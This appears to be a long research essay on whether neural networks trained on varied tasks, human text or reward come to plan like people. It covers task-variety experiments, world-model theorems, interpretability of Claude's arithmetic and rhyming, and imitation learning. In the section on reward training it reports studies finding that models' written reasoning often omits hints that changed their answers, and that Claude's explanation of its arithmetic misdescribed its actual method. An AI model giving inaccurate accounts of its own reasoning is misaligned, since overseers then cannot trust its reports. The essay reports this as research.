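When trained on up to about 64 lists, the network behaved as though it had memorised them and did badly on new ones. With more, it began to do better on new lists than memorisation would allow. The clearest change came between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Further training on the same lists moved the network towards memorisation below that threshold and towards the general formula above it. A smaller network had a lower threshold of around 2,900 lists.

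Above the threshold, the network did slightly worse on its training tasks than a perfect memoriser would have, so the general method it learned was not the best solution to the training problem. This supports Wentworth's case, because training can lead to generality even where the loss alone favours memorising. But it also means that generality may depend on the details of training. Weight decay lowered the threshold, while adding layers or widening them raised it.

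Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a small transformer on a related task. They found that the parts of the network that memorise and the parts that generalise learn at different speeds, and that more variety slows memorisation until the network learns the general method first. This differs from the natural explanation that the network runs out of room to memorise. Their theory also explains why a network may learn a general method and later lose it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) suggests that, beyond a second critical level of variety, the network keeps the general method permanently.

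The threshold seems to occur with more than one set of tasks. In the mathematical model of *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), it persists when the training tasks share structure, and its position doesn't depend on the tasks used for testing. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a similar transition using a measure of variety other than the number of tasks. Transformers trained with too little variety could learn new tasks only from the same range as the training tasks, while those trained with enough could learn tasks from the entire space.

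Harder problems need more variety. Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold was higher when tasks had more hidden numbers, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of inputs. Nobody knows how many distinct goals planning would require, since a single planning problem may involve thousands of relevant facts. Ridge regression is also the kind of line-fitting calculation that Sourbut didn't want to count as search. These experiments show that variety can produce a method that works on new problems, but the method doesn't have to compare plans.

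### People and transformers with the same training

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave small transformers and a total of 530 people across their experiments the same kinds of training data. On each trial, a person saw a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, with a copy of one of the pictures in the middle, and had to choose the right digit. This was always the digit three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Participants were not told this rule, but they learned after each trial whether they had been right. They could discover the rule or memorise the digit that went with each picture.

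The researchers varied how often pictures recurred, and measured the imbalance with a number called α. For one group, α was zero, meaning that all pictures were equally likely. For the others, a few pictures recurred often.

| Training data | People: new pictures | People: remembered pictures | Transformers: new pictures | Transformers: remembered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common (α = 0) | 86% | 7% | near 100% | chance |
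| A few pictures dominate (α = 4) | 17% | 97% | near chance | near 100% |

Guessing would be correct about 10 per cent of the time. The test with new pictures required the rule, while the test of remembered pictures removed the clues in the ring, so only memory could help. People and transformers both switched from the rule to memory around α = 1, and very few people or transformers learned both. When half the training trials had varied pictures and half had repetitive ones, 34 per cent of people and 62 per cent of transformers learned both.

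Training order affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied pictures before the repetitive ones used the rule better than people who saw them in the opposite order, and remembered individual pictures just as well. Transformers forgot the rule when the repetitive pictures came later. Network design also mattered, since two older types of network learned the training task but not the rule.

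This is good evidence that variety and repetition affect people and transformers in the same directions. It is weaker evidence about where general ability comes from, because the participants were adults who had spent years finding rules in school, games and work, while the transformers started with random weights. Variety led people to use an ability they already had, but it may have led the transformers to build one. The rule is also very simple compared with a plan.

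Variety is still a more promising shared cause than scarcity of data. Suppose the experiments on task variety raise p, the estimate without the human case, from 0.4 to 0.45, and the similar responses of people and transformers raise c from 0.2 to 0.3. With q still at 0.7, the estimate for a general planner rises from 0.46 to about 0.53. The human case contributes only about 0.08 of that 0.53, because the dispute over human evolution and the gentler pressure in pretraining both count against a larger change.

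### What competence with many goals requires

A different approach is to ask what any agent must have learned if it can achieve many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such an agent's choices contain a model of its world. This world model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given situation will lead to each possible next situation.

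The proof assumes a world with a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, at least two possible actions, and probabilities that never change. The agent sees the full situation and chooses without randomness. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

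Anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 80 per cent of the best possible success rate, so δ = 0.2. The error is then at most 0.11 if the agent can handle sequences of 51 subgoals, and at most 0.025 if it can handle 1,001. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it is competent with long enough goals.

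The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, an agent might have a lever that sometimes turns on a light. An observer asks it to make the light come on either at most 30 times in 100 pulls or more than 30 times, and the agent's first action shows which goal it will attempt. A competent agent will pick the more likely outcome. The observer can work out how often the lever turns on the light by repeating this with different numbers and finding where the agent's choice changes.

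A second theorem covers agents whose goals must be achieved by their first action. Such an agent can perform perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The need for a world model comes from goals that take several steps.

Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a random world with 20 situations and 5 actions. These agents broke the assumptions, because they failed completely on some goals of every length. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became competent with longer goals.

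They also draw a conclusion about human evolution from their proof, which uses simple choices between goals in a world with one agent. If a mistake could be fatal, an animal would have to make such choices well at the first attempt, and would therefore need a world model. Special explanations based on social life or uncertain resources might then be unnecessary. The argument is consistent with Ruthenis's view that fatal failure is important, but it is an alternative to Potts's explanation, since a stable world can also be deadly. But the theorem only shows what a competent animal must have learned, so it can't explain why some lineages became competent and others died out.

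An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) is closer to variability selection. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned which things cause which. Adapting to new goals in a fixed environment doesn't always require this knowledge. A forager who always finds ripe fruit and birds together can use either as a sign of the other. If something drives the birds away, the forager needs to know that the fruit attracts the birds and not the reverse.

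An agent can have a world model without being capable of retargetable search. The theorem assumes that the agent already succeeds at a wide range of goals, so it gives no reason to expect that training will produce such an agent. It also doesn't specify how the agent chooses its actions, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't shown that it plans with the model. The taxi driver who relies on memorised routes, for example, never works out a route from a map, but a passenger could reconstruct much of the city map from enough of those routes.

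Memorising every answer soon becomes impossible, though. A world with only 20 situations has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten situations to visit, about 25 times the number of weights in Llama 3.1 405B. An agent that handles nearly all of them must be using some shorter method, such as searching for a plan with a world model or applying a large set of rules that each cover many similar sequences. Both are consistent with the theorem, and only Wentworth's argument about compactness favours planning.

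## Learning from the written products of human reasoning

A language model might learn to plan as people do without sharing the causes that led people to plan. People wrote most of its training text, and much of what they wrote resulted from planning, arguing and working things out. The model may learn these abilities from the text, much as it learns French.

### What writing leaves out

When Benito found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, the written record he left was probably a few enquiries, a booking and a message with the address. These don't show how he thought of places to try or why he dropped most of them. Most writing similarly leaves out much of the reasoning that produced it. A published proof omits the failed attempts and may present its steps in the reverse of the order in which the mathematician found them. Worked solutions, forum arguments and transcripts of people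 thinking aloud keep more of the process, but only the part that the person noticed.

Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, proposes that the brain works in two formats. One is continuous and parallel, and handles things like catching a ball, but people can't put its contents into words. The other, which handles planning and logic, uses discrete symbols, mostly one at a time, and people can report what is in it. If this theoretical proposal is roughly right, text is a better record of planning than of perception or movement.

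### Copying without a shared cause

Copying is an exception to the shared-cause rule, because it can give a network a feature whose original cause was specific to humans. Models write "went" rather than "goed" because English speakers do, although nothing in a model's own situation would have produced the irregular form. A network could similarly acquire a habit of thought that people have because of their genome or their ancestors' climate, if the habit leaves enough of a trace in their writing.

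The formula needs another term for this. Let k be the probability that human text gives a network the feature in a case where there is no shared cause and the network would otherwise lack it. The estimate becomes

c·q + (1 − c)·(p + k(1 − p))

With the last section's values (p = 0.45, c = 0.3, q = 0.7), the estimate for a general planner is 0.53 if k is 0, 0.54 if k is 0.05, and 0.83 if k is 0.8. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether predicting people's text makes a network work the way people do.

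### Predicting what a writer will put next

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model that has read "8633" has to factor it to predict what follows. People make mistakes without trying to, but predicting which mistake someone will make requires understanding that person well. People also spend hours on text that the model has to predict immediately. To assign high probability to the true next word, the model has to capture the thoughts that led to it.

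Yudkowsky argues that a model can predict people well without thinking like them, just as someone who can predict how a flint handaxe will chip doesn't work like flint. The model's training task is different from being human, and harder, so he would be surprised if such models ended up thinking as humans do.

Commenters disputed the word "harder". Any task can be hard or easy depending on the standard of performance. Predicting the signals from one's own retina well enough to get by as a person is easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly, but nobody does the latter. Another commenter pointed out that, for the question of whether the two kinds of system think differently, what matters is mostly whether the tasks differ, not which is harder. Yudkowsky endorsed a more modest reading, in which the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. That is surely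 right, but it leaves open how far real training gets and by what route.

Jacob Cannell accepts that models capture the process behind the text and thinks this makes them very human. He regards training on human text as a form of distillation, in which human brains take the place of the large network that a smaller one learns to imitate. The text contains plans and value judgements as well as facts, so a model trained on it should acquire something of these too. He doesn't think this makes models safe, since people often have conflicting goals themselves.

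A critic replied that the same argument would apply to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which would learn from the same data yet work nothing like a person. Cannell answered that such a machine would end up recreating human brains inside itself. The critic was unconvinced, because a system can contain a model of a person without itself thinking like a person. Cannell's better argument is that real systems have limited computing power, which may leave few efficient solutions for either brains or networks to find.

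Learning from human text is less like distillation than it looks. In distillation, engineers usually train the small network on the probability that the large one gives to every possible answer. Human text contains only the word chosen at each point, comes from millions of different writers, and leaves out most of the thinking between the words.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues against the view that the training task alone rules out human-like thought. It points out that, according to the predictive coding theory, the brain also learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. If that is right, learning by prediction is compatible with human thought, though a network may still learn to predict text in other ways.

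### Cheaper ways to produce the same text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for quirks that training on next-word prediction should leave in a model. They compared these quirks to human back pain, which people get partly because the mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs. They expected models to do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

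In one task, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was a likely one and 13 per cent when it was unlikely. It also did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. A person counting along the alphabet would find both equally tedious, but the shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet. In one message with a shift of 12, the hidden sentence was about something that wasn't exactly planned from the beginning, but GPT-4 produced a fluent line about the apocalypse.

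Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent when it wasn't. It could multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but did badly when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. McCoy and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat language models as a distinct type of system. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But they show that a model can answer familiar problems correctly without reliably running the procedure a person would use.

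A model can also learn a general procedure that differs from the human one. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied simple machines that change state with each input. For example, a light switch might receive 100 instructions, each either "flip" or "do nothing". The obvious method is to follow the switch through all 100 steps. A network can instead count the flips in parallel and check whether the total is even. When a machine has no such trick, the network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 steps.

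Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 of these machines. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs reached over 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences. There were far too many possible sequences to memorise, so the networks had learned something general. But on the light-switch task, they failed when a sequence contained an unusual number of flips. Apparently they had learned to tell odd from even only for the numbers of flips that came up in training.

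When the researchers trained transformers with a bias towards recent text to write out each intermediate state, the transformers learned the step-by-step method and stayed perfectly accurate, even on longer sequences. This suggests that a network can learn a human procedure from text that includes the steps, but may learn a different one from text that gives only the results. Since most writing leaves out most of the steps, k should be well below 1.

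Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, take the sceptical view further. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph of words and hold that models track how language continues rather than what is true. They think larger models only do this more smoothly. Models do usually draw each token from a probability distribution, but so would a system that arrived at its probabilities by planning, so the description can't rule out planning. Researchers have to look inside a model to learn where its probabilities come from.

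### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a prompt to the next token. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, which are units that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They then mapped which features drove which others, and tested the map by suppressing or activating features in the real model.

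For the sum 36 + 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other used only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, the explanation it generated was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

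Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn mental arithmetic without such guidance. This is a problem for Cannell's view, because the model used another method to add the numbers even though textbook addition is all over the internet and the model can recite it.

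People don't always use the textbook method either. Many would add 59 to 36 by adding 60 and taking away 1. They can also be wrong about their own thinking. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. Models and people can therefore both give explanations that don't match what they did, although the causes may differ.

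*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why asking a model questions can't close this gap. A model's explanation comes from a separate computation that takes the finished answer as input and may not involve the process that produced it. If an explanation omits a known cause of the answer, a transcript can't show whether the model didn't use that cause in explaining itself or used it without mentioning it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tried to improve self-explanations by training models on correct descriptions of their internal workings. The models could then describe some workings that were not in the training examples, and a model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it.

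### One adder for many problems

The model reused parts of its addition mechanism in other contexts. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations. In one citation, the model predicted the year of volume 36 of *Polymer* from the journal's founding around 1960. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

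*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a newer example, which Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. A group of just 28 neurons in one layer helps compute both ordinary sums and sums with months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 8 and 6 in ordinary base ten instead of using a separate calculator for months. The group performs several parallel calculations that are each ambiguous alone but together determine the answer.

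Nanda and colleagues trained a small network only on clock arithmetic, and it learned to add by rotating angles. Llama's adder instead works in base ten, which probably comes partly from the way people write numbers, since nothing about months or hours favours base ten. So human text may have shaped how the model represents the problem even where it did not supply the procedure. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) makes the compatible claim that training a network to predict the next token can organise its activity into something that works like a calculation procedure. In the model it examines, this happened after the model had learned syntax and word meanings.

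### Changing the end of a rhyme

Writing a rhyming couplet, unlike addition, involves choosing a way to reach a goal. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a first line that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that didn't rhyme.

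This is retargeting on a very small scale. The researchers changed only the goal, and the model found a new way to reach it. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. A line of verse is also a short plan, and its kind of goal is very common in the training text. We also can't tell from the result whether the model copied this habit from poets or found it independently, since choosing the word early helps anyone who has to end a line on a particular word.

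### Logic problems with believable answers

Comparing behaviour is easier than comparing mechanisms, but the results are harder to interpret. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) reviews cases where models match people well, such as in rating how concrete a word is. But models often give less varied answers than people do, and small changes in wording can alter the results.

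Some of the closest matches between humans and neural networks are in their mistakes. Consider the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would show that dogs, which also need water, are flowers. Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on logical judgement a content effect. In a well-known 1983 experiment, people accepted about 70 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and about 10 per cent of those with unbelievable ones.

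Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found the same bias in several language models. They also gave the models a puzzle that involves choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule. People do much better when the rule is about something familiar, such as a minimum drinking age, than when it is about arbitrary letters and numbers, and so did the models. The models also tended to be less certain on problems that took people longer.

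Cannell's view predicts these similarities, but so does the account in *Embers of Autoregression*. A believable conclusion is also a likely piece of text, so a model that favours likely text will accept it whether or not it reasons as people do. Bertolazzi and colleagues (2025) found that models' internal representations of "valid" and "plausible" are similar. Pushing a model's activity towards "plausible" made it more likely to judge an argument valid, and models in which these representations were more similar had stronger content effects. This explains the models' errors without assuming that they reason as people do, although the same confusion could conceivably underlie the human errors too.

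### A model trained on human choices

Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a more direct attempt to copy people. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which over 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each experiment as text. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights to predict the choices. They calculated the loss only on the participants' responses and adjusted only a set of added weights, equal in number to 0.15 per cent of the originals.

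The researchers tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of training. Its average loss per choice was 0.44, which corresponds to giving the actual choice a typical probability of 64 per cent. The loss was 0.58 (56 per cent) for the original Llama and 0.56 (57 per cent) for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur also predicted choices well when the experimenters changed the cover story of a task or added an option, and in a test of logical reasoning unlike anything in its training data. Llama had evidently learned a good deal about human choices from ordinary text, since it did almost as well as the specialised models before it was trained on any of the experiments.

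Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that a model can predict people's choices without having the mechanisms behind them. People can usually hold about seven digits in mind, but Centaur could recall as many as 256. It would also give reaction times of a millisecond, which no person could achieve. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to pick one particular option every time. Centaur often still gave the answers that people had given to the original task, which suggests that it was relying more on patterns in the data than on understanding the task.

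Centaur's success on changed tasks makes it unlikely that it only memorised its training data. But the objections are serious for anyone who wants to use it to infer how people plan. The training data record what people chose but not how they decided, and the digit test shows that Centaur learned to copy those choices without acquiring even a very basic limit on human thought.

### Rewarding the right answer

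Pretraining trains a model to assign higher probability to human text, including its bad arguments. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers instead rewards correct final answers, whether or not a person would have reasoned the same way. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this change as a move from minimising prediction error to maximising reward.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published details of such a method with its model R1 in January 2025. The model attempts each problem several times. Training scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then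 raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones.

If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and all of them fail, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will have at least one success in fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight, while a model that succeeds one time in five will have at least one in 83 per cent of them. Reward therefore mostly strengthens abilities the model already shows occasionally, which it acquired largely from human text.

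DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it any examples of human reasoning after pretraining, partly because such examples might limit what it could discover. Its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 16 per cent to over 70. Its attempts grew longer, and it began to go back and check its work. It also mixed English and Chinese in ways that were hard to read, and the reward did not discourage this.

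Models may still get habits such as checking their work from people. In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues gave two small models, a Qwen and a Llama, the same reward training on a number puzzle. Qwen reached about 60 per cent accuracy and Llama about 30. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its work, backtrack, set subgoals and work backwards from the target, while Llama rarely did. Llama caught up when the researchers trained it on examples of these habits before the reward training, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Further pretraining on mathematical web text rich in these habits also worked.

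Some of the best evidence for copying is that the models learned two parts of planning, setting subgoals and working backwards, from text that showed the process. Reward then made the models use them more.

Researchers disagree about how far reward training goes beyond what pretraining provides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reward-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given hundreds. A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256, so reward training may make rare solutions common without adding new ones. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by adjusting a base model's internal activity at about 12 per cent of its tokens, which closed up to 91 per cent of the performance gap between it and a reasoning model without changing the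 weights. However, researchers at Nvidia found that much longer reward training on varied tasks produced solutions that the base model never reached in any number of attempts they tried.

Reward training weakens some marks of imitation but doesn't remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their earlier tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained this way. o1 did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, unless the tasks were hard. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely, and it wrote more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

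A model's written reasoning can also leave out what led to the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Rewarding correct answers does not directly encourage a model to report such influences, although on long problems it does encourage the model to write down steps that it needs later.

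Training with reward can produce reasoning that looks more like a discussion than like one person thinking. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models raise questions, change perspective and resolve disagreements within a single answer much more than ordinary models do. Base models began to do this more when the researchers rewarded them only for accuracy. The pattern plausibly comes from written arguments between people. An author planning alone need not think this way, so even a useful habit learned from human text may not match how an individual brain plans.

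For a general planner, the evidence supports a modest value of k. Text that shows the steps can teach parts of planning, but most text doesn't show them, and models often reach the same result another way. Suppose k is 0.3, and the direct pressure from rewarded problem-solving raises p from 0.45 to 0.5. With c and q unchanged, the estimate rises from 0.53 to 0.67. The human case now contributes about 0.17 of that 0.67, and nearly two-thirds of its contribution comes through copying.

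## Bodies, action and feedback

When Benito was looking for housing, the answer to each enquiry changed what he had to do next. If one place was full, he could try another. In pretraining, a language model's predictions don't change what it reads next, because the next token is always the one the author wrote. People learn to plan while acting and dealing with the results. If planning comes from that experience, reading about other people's plans may be a poor substitute for it.

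### Acting, sensing and correcting

In closed-loop control, a system acts, senses the result and uses it to choose the next action. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm enough. A heater that runs for an hour every morning is open-loop, and it will overheat the room on a mild day.

*Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) describes animal behaviour as closed-loop control. A very simple animal that is short of nutrients moves at random. Food is unevenly spread, so moving tends to take the animal somewhere better, and it can stop once it has absorbed enough. The action removes the condition that caused it, and the animal doesn't need an internal picture of its surroundings. Cisek proposes that nervous systems evolved by extending this kind of control to more and more distant parts of the world.

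Planning would extend it to the future. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a monkey that can't reach a piece of fruit but can walk out along the branch until the fruit is within reach. To choose to walk in order to get the fruit, the monkey has to predict what it will be able to do later. Walking along the branch is a small example of the subgoals in Wentworth's argument.

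### From controlling movement to trying out actions

The proposed link between movement and planning is the forward model, a mechanism that predicts the sensory results of a command to the muscles. Animals need one because sensory feedback is slow. If a hand moves at one metre a second and what the eyes see takes a tenth of a second to affect the movement, the brain is reacting to a position 10 cm behind the hand. A forward model that receives a copy of each command can estimate where the hand is now, so the brain can correct the movement without waiting for feedback.

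The same mechanism could run offline if the brain stopped a command from reaching the muscles and sent only the copy to the forward model. The predicted result would then become the starting point for the next command. After several rounds, the brain would have a predicted outcome for a whole sequence of actions, which it could compare with the goal before trying a different sequence. *Entrainment and motor emulation approaches to joint action* illustrates this with a heating system whose commands go only to its forward model, so the simulated room warms up while the real one stays cold. The philosopher Rick Grush suggests that such models let people plan and consider what would happen if things were different.

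A forward model of this kind contains no goal, so it would suit a planner that can be given new goals. It predicts where a hand will end up whether the person wants to pick up a cup or push it away. But planning also requires a way to propose sequences of actions and a way to judge them. Errors also accumulate when the model runs offline, because no feedback corrects them. If each predicted step is off by 2 mm in the same direction, the prediction is off by 10 cm after 50 steps.

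Imagined movements resemble real ones. *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* reviews studies that found they take about as long as real movements, take longer when the task is harder, and can raise the heart rate in proportion to the imagined effort. In *Motor imagery, forward models and the cerebellum*, Miall (2024) finds the case for forward models in imagined action convincing, but still treats the idea as a hypothesis and suggests tests, such as disrupting brain activity with magnetic pulses.

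Finding housing for 13 people requires more abstract thought than imagining a reach. Pezzulo and colleagues connect the two through the brain's navigation system, which includes the hippocampus and the grid cells of the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. As a rat moves through a maze, activity in this system sometimes represents positions ahead of the animal. Similar activity appears when rats track the pitch of a sound, when monkeys weigh the size of a reward against its probability, and when people compare fictional characters by competence and popularity. They take this as a sign that abstract thought reuses the navigation system.

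The evidence suggests reuse, but a shared code for position doesn't prove that the brain uses the same planning procedure in each case. Some of this activity also appears before an animal has any experience of navigating, so part of the system may be inborn. That would make human planning a weaker guide to what networks learn in training.

### The kitten carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether animals have to move themselves in order to learn to use their eyes. They reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten walked freely, and its movements pulled the other around, so both received equivalent visual input. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The active kittens could tell the two sides apart, while the passive ones showed no sign of it.

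Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, describe a follow-up in which each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while being carried. It passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, so general timidity can't explain the result. In another experiment, people wore prisms that shifted their view to one side. They adapted when they walked, but not when they rode in a wheelchair, even if they controlled it themselves. This suggests that people learn the consequences of a particular kind of movement, which is a narrower ability than planning.

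Other researchers had difficulty replicating the kitten study. One team suspected that the passive kittens had paid less attention, so they raised kittens that couldn't walk but could watch toy cars race, or could operate a go-cart by lifting their heads. These kittens did distinguish the two sides of the cliff. However, Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out in *Where Is the Action in Perception?* that these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so they weren't wholly passive. The original passive kittens might also have seen the drop clearly but not learned how to move their legs in response.

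A later experiment put pairs of mice on trackballs in virtual reality. One mouse controlled what both saw, and the other's visual cortex developed abnormally. But the passive mouse's movements also had no regular connection to what it saw, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of losing control. The deficit may also be easy to reverse. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* reports that the missing brain responses emerged after the mice first experienced normal feedback.

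Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to isolate the effect of controlling movement. They blindfolded 35 pairs of people and gave each person a sensor that vibrated according to the distance of nearby objects. A wooden bar joined the two sensors, so both people felt the same movements and vibrations, but only one of them controlled the movement. Having control made no detectable difference to how well people judged which of two objects was wider. These were adults, though, and several said they had used strategies that didn't rely on perceiving space.

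The animal studies are good evidence that feedback helps in learning to guide movement, but much weaker evidence that a learner has to control its own experience. None of the tasks in these studies required planning.

### Agents that found their way blind

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained networks to move through simulated copies of real houses without sight or touch. The networks received only their own position and heading and the coordinates of their destination, and training rewarded them for getting closer to it and for arriving. Their design included a general-purpose memory but nothing that resembled a map.

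In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached their destination 95.1 per cent of the time. Their paths scored 62.9 per cent for efficiency, where 100 means always taking the shortest route. A hand-written wall-following program scored only 46 per cent, even though the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall. Agents without memory almost never arrived. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel.

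To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it into a second blind agent at the original starting point. This agent skipped the first one's detours and scored 85.0 per cent for efficiency. When the second agent started with a blank memory instead, it scored about 13 points lower, so the memory accounts for about 13 of the 22 points gained. The memory was equally useful for the return journey. They also trained a separate network to draw floor plans from the memory. Its plans overlapped with the real ones by 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent when the memory came from an untrained agent.

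The destination is an input, so the network can find routes to many places with the same weights. It can therefore be retargeted within a narrow range of goals, though its designers provided the input that specifies the goal. This is also consistent with the theorems by Richens and colleagues that competence at many long tasks requires a world model.

But a loop was not enough to produce maps. An agent trained in one house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes there and failed completely in new houses. The researchers also found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with depth cameras, which may have had easier ways to solve the task. Later results are also mixed. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports compact internal models in an agent trained on thousands of small mazes, whereas the agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep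 Behavior Analysis* (2025) foraged without structured maps. As with variety, a network seems to learn the general method when no easier method works in training.

### Learning from a recording

Someone who has learned to drive only by watching videos of an excellent driver has never seen the car drift towards the edge of the road. A small mistake puts them in a situation the videos didn't cover, where they are likely to make another. Pretraining has the same weakness, because the model is given the correct text to continue from even after it predicts a wrong word. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own mistakes.

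The cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, each wrong step costs 1, and the learner errs with probability ε in situations that the expert gets into. In the worst case, one error ruins every remaining step. An error at the first step then costs T, an error at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

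Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the simpler limit of εT² in 2010. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the sum is about 5 and the simpler limit is 10.

A year later, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon analysed a method in which the learner acts, the expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains on those answers as well. If each mistake adds at most u to the total loss, the limit is of order uεT. With u = 1, that is 0.1 in the example, a hundredth of the earlier limit. But ε now has to be low in the situations the learner itself reaches, which may be harder to achieve. If a mistake can't be undone, u may be nearly as large as T, which removes the advantage.

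These limits describe the worst case, and copying from recordings often works better. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that the added difficulty of long tasks can disappear under certain conditions when the learner trains with a logarithmic loss, as language models do. Internet text also contains many mistakes and corrections, so a model trained on it can learn something about recovering from errors.

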